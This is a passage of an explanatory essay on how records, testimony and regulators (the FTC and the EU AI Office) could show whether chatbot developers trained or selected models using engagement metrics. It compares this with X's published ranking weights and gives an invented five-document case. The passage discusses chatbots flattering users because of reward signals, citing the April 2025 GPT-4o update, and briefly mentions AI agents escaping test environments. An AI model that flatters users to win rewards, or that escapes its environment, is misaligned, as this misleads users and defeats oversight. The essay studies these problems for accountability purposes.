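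X published the weights again on 13 August 2026, in a much larger release. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report to the moderators. Copying a post's link was worth about 20 points, or 40 likes, according to Social Media Today.

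X multiplies each of these weights by the predicted probability of the action, so they aren't exchange rates between actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the weights partly reflect how rare an action is. If X predicts that a user is 40 times less likely to copy a post's link than to like the post, the two predictions add the same amount to its score. A 0.1% predicted chance that the user will report a post subtracts 0.234 points, enough to cancel a 47% chance of a like.

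The weights also go out of date quickly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of the code, the X user Mick reports that the weight for "not interested" changed from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. Mick also gives the like a new weight of 0.708, so one "not interested" cancelled about 79 likes in December, down from about 86 in August. The penalty weakened relative to likes, but anyone who saw only the "not interested" weight would have thought it had become harsher.

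### Field names, formulas and testimony

| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name | Google's "goodClicks" | The company had a place for the number in its data | Whether anyone used it, and for what |
| Formula without weights | TikTok's equation, X in January 2026 | Which predictions went into the score | How much each one counted |
| Formula with weights | Facebook's points, X in August 2026 | Direct use, and relative importance on a given date | Later changes, and anything outside the formula |
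| Testimony | Nayak on Navboost | That a named signal affected the ranking | The exact weight |

The field name is the weakest evidence because the field would be almost as likely to exist whether the company ranks by clicks or only tests with them. Suppose the probability that a search company has a field for good clicks is 0.95 if it ranks by clicks and 0.85 if it only tests with them. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, which raises even odds to about 53%. A formula that adds clicks to the ranking score can nearly settle the question by itself, because it would be very unlikely to exist if clicks were only a test metric.

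But a published formula may not be the one the company runs. For example, Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that X never updated its 2023 code, despite Musk's promise. When X released its code in August 2026, readers commenting on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* asked how anyone could be sure that the website used it. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said that people could look at the same ranking code the platform uses every day. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers had trained and run the scoring system before the release. Their test shows that the published code works, but not that X uses the same code and settings for its feed.

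Testimony can close this gap, because an engineer could confirm under oath that a particular formula was in use on a particular day, or explain what a field was for. Nayak gave similar testimony about Navboost, but nobody has publicly done so for Twitter's political labels.

### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

A feed such as X scores the available posts whenever someone opens it, so a changed weight can affect the order straight away. Because the scoring formula is part of the running product, a person who had the formula, the predictions and the filters could work out why one post appeared above another.

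The reward formula is used to train a chatbot but normally not to write its answers, so the company could delete the formula without changing them. Even if a leak included the formula and identified the model trained with it, the formula might not account for every habit, because a model can inherit some from earlier updates, as OpenAI's did with its habit of mentioning goblins.

Nor can an outsider work backwards from the finished model to the separate rewards. In the idealized case described earlier, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(R/β), apart from a factor that is the same for all answers to a prompt. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt x, this gives

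log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] − log [π(y′ | x)/π₀(y′ | x)] = [R(x, y) − R(x, y′)]/β.

An auditor with both the starting model π₀ and the trained model π could calculate the left side and learn which answer had the higher total reward. But R is a sum, so the auditor couldn't tell how much each reward contributed. If training made a closing offer e² ≈ 7.4 times more likely relative to an answer without one, the right side equals 2. That 2 could have come entirely from an engagement reward, entirely from a helpfulness reward, or half from each. In practice, outsiders rarely have the starting model of a commercial chatbot, and real training doesn't reach the ideal solution.

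Feeds are beginning to have a similar problem. Leibniz-HBI argues that preferences which used to be visible in X's code are now inside the trained model. X's code still shows what the model predicts, such as a like or a block, and how heavily each prediction is weighted. A chatbot's model produces words, and its parameters have no labels showing whether it was trained to raise, for example, the return rate.

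Chai's chatbot is an exception because its reward model was used during the conversation to score drafts and select one, much as a feed scores posts. If the code for such a chatbot leaked along with the definition of what its reward model predicted, outsiders could see the role of the engagement metric almost as directly as they can for X.

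## Which records would settle the question and who can obtain them

To find out which role an engagement metric played, an investigator needs the developer's own records, most of which are routine technical files. A finished chatbot's answers don't show the separate rewards used to train it, and they show even less about A/B tests and launch rules.

| Role | Records that would confirm it | Records that would count against it | How they can mislead |
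|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The settings of the training run, with an engagement score at a weight above zero; the definition of the labels behind that score; a trail from usage logs to the training data | A complete list of the run's reward signals, each traced to labels that don't come from usage | The weight may be zero, the score may have an innocent name, or the file may belong to another version |
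| A/B selection | A test plan that made the engagement metric decisive before the test began; results for all candidates; a decision note that cites the metric | The launch of a candidate that did worse on the metric, with no separate reason for rejecting the leader | Several metrics may favour the same candidate, or someone may have written the note afterwards |
| Release gate | Written launch criteria with a threshold; review minutes; a candidate that reviewers rejected for missing it | Complete criteria without a usage metric; the launch of a candidate that missed the threshold | The criteria may be a draft, or managers may routinely waive them |
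| Business target | Company goals or bonus rules that name the metric and a figure | Complete goals for the period that leave the metric out | The goal doesn't show how staff were to reach it |

### Following a reward back to the user

To find out whether return visits were part of the reward for a certain update, an investigator would start with the run configuration, the file that the training software reads when a run begins. It lists the starting model, the prompts, the reward signals with their weights, and the penalty β for moving away from the starting model. She might find the line "user_value: 0.15", which would show only that something called user_value was meant to count towards the reward.

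Next she needs the label definition for the reward model that produces this score, which may be only a few lines of code. The code might label an old answer 1 if the user gave it a thumbs-up, or if the user wrote again the next day. The score would be based on user ratings in the first case and on the return rate in the second, but the run configuration would look the same in both.

The third record is the data lineage. It shows which logs a dataset came from, which program processed them and which training runs used the result. Without it, the investigator can't be sure that anyone built the dataset described in the label definition, or that the training run in question used it.

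### Genuine files that mislead

Engineers sometimes give a reward signal a weight of zero so they can watch the score during training without it affecting the model. A leaked configuration with the line "retention_score: 0.0" might make headlines, but it would be evidence that this score was not a reward in that run. Because a team can start a weight at zero and raise it later, the investigator should also ask for the run's log, which records the weights the software actually used.

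A small weight can be misleading too. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 1 and its scores typically differ by 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, while predicted returns have a weight of 0.05 and scores that typically differ by 20. Helpfulness then typically changes the reward by 0.5 and predicted returns change it by 1, so predicted returns count twice as much despite their smaller weight.

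Like Google's "goodClicks", a database field for session length shows only that the company could store the number. Data lineage records would show whether any training run read it. A design document that proposes a retention reward shows that someone had the idea, and perhaps that a manager liked it. An investigator would need records of a training run that used the reward to show that the company carried out the proposal.

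Files from the wrong version of a model are probably the easiest to mistake for proof. OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately before combining some of them in one update, so its servers must hold settings for many experiments that never reached the public. A run configuration needs to be linked to the launched model, for instance by a run number that also appears in the launch record.

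A score's name doesn't reliably show what it measures. A score called "satisfaction" may be based on return visits, and one called "engagement" may be based on labels from paid annotators. Records showing where the labels came from would settle the question. Showing that a signal rises and falls with usage isn't enough, because hearts on Meta AI did too, and they were ratings.

### Finding the number that decided a test

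The results page of an A/B test can show dozens of metrics, and after the test a manager can usually find one that supports the launch, so it matters which metric the test plan named beforehand. If the plan named the seven-day return rate as the primary metric before the test began, and the team then launched the candidate with the best rate, that is good evidence of A/B selection. The managers may still have followed a different metric from the one in the plan.

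Past launches can help when a single test can't, as with HH, which led on both measures. Suppose an investigator gets the results of many tests and finds five in which ratings and return rate favoured different candidates. In four of the five, the company launched the one with the better return rate. If a company follows its preferred metric 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio for return rate over ratings is

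(0.9⁴ × 0.1) / (0.1⁴ × 0.9) = 729.

Five launches would nearly settle the question if the decisions were independent and the losing candidates had no other serious fault. Tests in which both metrics agreed add no evidence, however many there are. An investigator who receives only the winners' results can't make this calculation.

The best evidence that reviewers applied a release gate is minutes in which they reject a model for missing its threshold, since written criteria alone show only that the rule existed. If every candidate passed, the rule may have had no effect, or engineers may have dropped weak candidates before review.

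OpenAI's records from after the April 2025 update may be more useful than its earlier ones. After that update, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good. If it kept these promises, there should be a written approval for each later update. A record of a launch blocked despite good A/B results would be especially useful because it would show that usage numbers didn't decide that launch.

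### Why one clean file proves little

A company under suspicion might release a run configuration that contains no engagement metric. Suppose an engagement reward, if there was one, had a 50% chance of being recognizable in that file, because it could instead have a vague name or belong to a different stage of training. The probability of a clean file is then 50% with an engagement reward and 100% without one, so a reader who started at even odds would still put the probability of a reward at 33%. If a wider search had a 90% chance of finding such a reward, a reader starting from the same even odds would put it at about 9% after an empty result.

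That wider search has to go in two directions. One starts from the launched model and works back through every stage of post-training, tracing each reward signal to its labels. The other starts from the logs of sessions and return visits and lists every training run that used them. The second search doesn't rely on signal names, so it finds signals whose names are misleading. It would also find training examples that the company chose by predicting whether users would continue the conversation, which a list of rewards would omit.

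The company should also state how far back it looked, since a model's behavior can come from an older model that it was built on or whose answers it was trained on. A statement that one training run used no engagement reward doesn't rule out such a reward in the training of those older models.

A good way to test a search of the files is to check whether it finds something already known to be there. For the April 2025 update, it should find the reward based on thumbs ratings. If it misses that, its failure to find a reward based on return visits is weak evidence that none existed. The denial would also be more credible from a named person who had seen the files and would face a penalty for lying.

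### Whether the signal caused the behaviour

Complete records could prove that a company rewarded return visits without showing that this made the chatbot flatter people. In its account of the April update, OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs reward, but says only that the changes "may have played a part" in the sycophancy and that user feedback "likely" amplified it. It is even more cautious about memory, saying it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

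The direct test is to retrain the model without the signal and compare the two models, but the result can depend on how the remaining reward is weighted. In the earlier invented example, the developer cut the weight of the primary reward from 1 to 0.7 to make room for a thumbs reward weighted at 0.3, and the model flattered users in 27% of its answers. Removing the thumbs reward lowers that figure to 17% if the primary weight stays at 0.7, and to 10% if it returns to 1. The second comparison is better if the developer would have kept the old weight had it never added thumbs ratings.

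Changes can also interact, as OpenAI suspected they had in the April update. Take these invented rates of flattery:

| | Without the other changes | With the other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the thumbs reward | 10% | 12% |
| With the thumbs reward | 12% | 30% |

Adding the reward to the old model raises flattery by 2 points, while removing it from the new model lowers flattery by 18. With 1,000 test prompts for each model, the standard error of the first difference is about 1.4 points, so the team could easily have taken the increase for noise. The second difference is ten times its standard error. A court might reasonably care more about the second, because the company launched the reward and the other changes together. But the other changes could be blamed equally, since removing them instead would also lower the rate by 18 points.

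OpenAI named three areas of change, "among others". Testing every combination of three changes takes eight models, and each should be trained more than once because two runs with the same settings can turn out differently. Only the developer can do this, and it would be expensive. Testing candidates the company already has would be cheaper. If some of the candidates other than HH had no thumbs reward and flattered users much less, that would be decent evidence that the reward was to blame, though the recipes may have differed in other ways.

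To find out whether choosing models by return rate in A/B tests caused flattery, an investigator should compare the launched model with the one the company would have launched under a different rule. If both flatter users equally often, the selection rule didn't cause the flattery. A release gate can have caused it only if the gate blocked a model that behaved better or discouraged the team from proposing one.

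### Four questions for a document request or a deposition

"Do you optimize for engagement?" is a poor question because a witness can truthfully answer no by thinking of session length or of the word "optimize". These four are harder to evade:

1. For each post-training run that contributed to the version of the model launched on [date], what signals affected the score of an answer, and what were the weight and scale of each signal throughout the run?
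2. For each of those signals, what event or human judgement supplied the labels? Did any label depend on whether, when or for how long a user continued a conversation or came back?
3. For each A/B test of candidates for that version, what was the primary metric before the test began, what were the results for every candidate, and which document records the choice?
4. Between [date] and [date], what numerical conditions involving usage did a candidate have to meet before launch, which candidates failed them, and who waived a condition?

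The first question covers every run that contributed to the model, so the company can't answer only for the last one. The second avoids the words "engagement" and "retention" because the company may use others. A lawyer could ask an engineer the second question about one signal at a time, starting with the signal whose name is hardest to understand. The most important words in the third are "every candidate", because the winner's results alone can't reveal the rule that chose it. The fourth includes waivers because a condition that managers always waive has little effect.

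### An invented file of five documents

Imagine that a former employee of Tallow, an invented company, gives a reporter five documents about version 7 of its chatbot.

1. In a January memo, the chief executive writes: "Seven-day return rate is the number that matters this year. I want 45% by December."
2. The configuration of training run 214 lists four reward signals: helpfulness (weight 0.60), safety (0.25), user_value (0.15) and return_predictor (0). The run's log confirms that these weights never changed, and that the software scaled all four scores to the same spread.
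3. The label definition for user_value gives an answer a 1 if the user sent another message the next day, and a 0 otherwise. A lineage record shows that run 214 loaded the reward model trained on these labels.
4. The results of an A/B test compare three candidates with the current model. Run 209 raised the return rate by 0.9 points and the share of thumbs-ups by 0.3. Run 214 raised them by 0.4 and 2.1, and run 220 by 0.1 and 0.5. A note at the bottom records that run 214 became version 7.
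5. A draft policy, dated a month after the launch, would forbid any update that lowers the return rate by more than one point.

The memo shows that the company had a business target but gives no information about training. A reporter who searched the configuration for "return" would find only a signal with zero weight and might wrongly conclude that the company didn't train the chatbot to bring users back. The label definition shows that the relevant signal is user_value, which predicts next-day return. Its weight is above zero, the lineage record links it to run 214, and the test results link run 214 to version 7. Because all the scores have the same spread, user_value counted about a quarter as much as helpfulness.

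The A/B results are evidence against selection on return rate, since run 209 had a better return rate and wasn't chosen. They don't rule it out, because run 209 may have failed a safety test, and the file doesn't include the decision note. The policy is a draft from after the launch, so it can't show that version 7 had to pass a gate.

The reporter can therefore write that Tallow trained version 7 partly to make people come back the next day, but not that Tallow chose it for bringing back the most users, because it didn't bring back the most. If version 7 also flatters people, the file doesn't show whether user_value is the reason. To find out, she would need a comparison with a model trained without that signal.

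### What the US Federal Trade Commission has asked for

People who sue a company can demand all these records and question its engineers, although protective orders usually keep the answers private. Government agencies can demand records without a lawsuit. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent orders to seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI (FTC, 2025). The orders are part of a study that has no specific law enforcement purpose.

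The text is broad. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines a companion product loosely enough to include a general assistant that offers advice or entertainment, and most of the questions reach back to January 2022. An official of the company must swear to the answers. Of its 23 numbered requests, these come closest to the roles:

| Request | What the company must provide | Role it could reveal |
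|---|---|---|
| 7(f) and 7(g) | Plans and practices meant to increase the number of users or the frequency or length of chats | Business target, possibly others |
| 11(b) and 11(c) | How it trained, fine-tuned and tested its models | Training reward, if the answer goes into that much detail |
| 12 | Standards for deployment, with metrics, thresholds and the job titles of those who approved each version | Release gate |
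| 19 | Research on anything that affects the frequency or length of chats, including A/B tests | A/B selection |
| 22(c) | The purposes for which it uses each kind of personal information | Training reward, through the data |

None of the requests mentions reward signals or their weights. A company that rewarded predicted return visits should probably disclose it under 7(g), which covers any practice "designed to" increase use or likely to do so. But the company decides what counts as such a practice. It must also provide documents "sufficient to show" how it trained its models, so it can submit a summary instead of the run configuration. The last request partly makes up for this, because it covers every document the company relied on to prepare its answers.

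The request about deployment may not cover the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It is limited to first versions and updates with "materially different or improved" features, capabilities, accuracy or reliability. OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so it could argue that the update doesn't qualify. Request 17 might help, since it covers all documents about employees' concerns over negative effects, including excessive use. The tone team's objections to HH would probably fall under it.

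The public is unlikely to see much of this. The FTC will report confidential business information only in aggregate or without names. A future FTC study might therefore report that several unnamed companies rewarded predicted return visits. That would fill the empty column in the earlier grid but would not show whether ChatGPT was trained this way.

The FTC's newer investigation has more force behind it but seems to focus on matters other than training objectives. In October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, citing Axios, reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing materials to that list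 and cites a source who says the agency plans to seek testimony from top executives.

The marketing materials could lead indirectly to the reward records. If a company told customers that it doesn't design its chatbot to hold their attention, investigators might want to check whether this was true. But neither report mentions training objectives, and top executives are unlikely to know the weights.

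### What developers must document in the European Union

European law addresses training objectives more directly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which must cover the key design choices in training and "what the model is designed to optimise for" (European Union, 2024, Annex XI).

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties, recommends 400 words for a single field that covers what the model is optimized for, the training methods and several other matters. The form's sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences to become more useful. A company could write this whether its preference data came from paid annotators, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or side-by-side choices in the app, and it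 would not need to list any weights.

Two other fields could help a little. One asks how and why the company made its key training choices, in about 200 words. The other is a box to tick if the training data included "user data", which would apply to thumbs-ups and return visits alike. The developers who signed the code promised to keep this documentation up to date, as the European Commission (2025) puts it in the chapter on transparency. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, but Meta did not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

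The form isn't public. The developer gives the relevant parts to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, only on request, and the AI Office must protect trade secrets. Under Article 91, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the AI Office can also request "any additional information that is necessary" to check whether a company complies with the Act. It could therefore ask for label definitions if it had reason to think a developer's answer about optimization was incomplete. Christoph explains that developers can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers, but that the unit overseeing the most powerful models is small.

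The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests from 29 August, one about security, outside testing and monitoring models after release, and one about copyright and summaries of training data. In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). No published account of these requests mentions what the models were trained to optimize for.

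GPT-4o also falls under a transition rule. According to EUbusiness, developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The April 2025 update came out before the 2025 cutoff, so the Commission may be unable to demand its documentation until August 2027.

### Outside evaluators and whistleblowers

The AI Office can also examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the source code, the model's parameters and the same access the developer's employees have. The training code and its settings might reveal the rewards. But the regulation concerns access to the model, and a company could object that old training logs aren't part of the model. The AI Office could then try to get the logs with a request for information.

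When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider whether they share owners or staff with the developer and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep business secrets confidential, so they couldn't publish a list of reward weights.

Developers of the most capable models must also have outside experts test them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told ECO and other journalists that she had asked the largest companies how they were doing this. These tests normally cover dangerous abilities and behaviour. An evaluator whose contract covers only the finished model can't trace a habit to a particular reward, even when working inside the company.

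An outside evaluator with access to the run records could tell the public a good deal without revealing trade secrets. A single sentence would be enough, such as "We traced every reward signal for this version to its labels, and none came from session length, further messages or return visits." Readers couldn't check the claim themselves, but they would know exactly what the evaluator had checked. The company would have to agree in advance to let the evaluator publish an unfavourable result too.

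An AI developer's employee may already have access to the records that would settle the question. People who work with AI developers can report possible violations of the AI Act through a secure online tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office treats these reports as confidential, so a report might start an investigation without the public hearing of it.

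This route is narrower than it looks because rewarding return visits is not in itself a violation. The employee would need to connect the reward to a legal duty, such as accurate documentation or the ban on harmful manipulation. California's general whistleblower law has a similar limit. It protects employees who tell a government agency about something they reasonably believe to be illegal, but it doesn't give the same protection to someone who sends a run configuration to a newspaper. An employee who gives the files to a reporter therefore risks being fired or sued, but a lawful report to an agency may stay secret.
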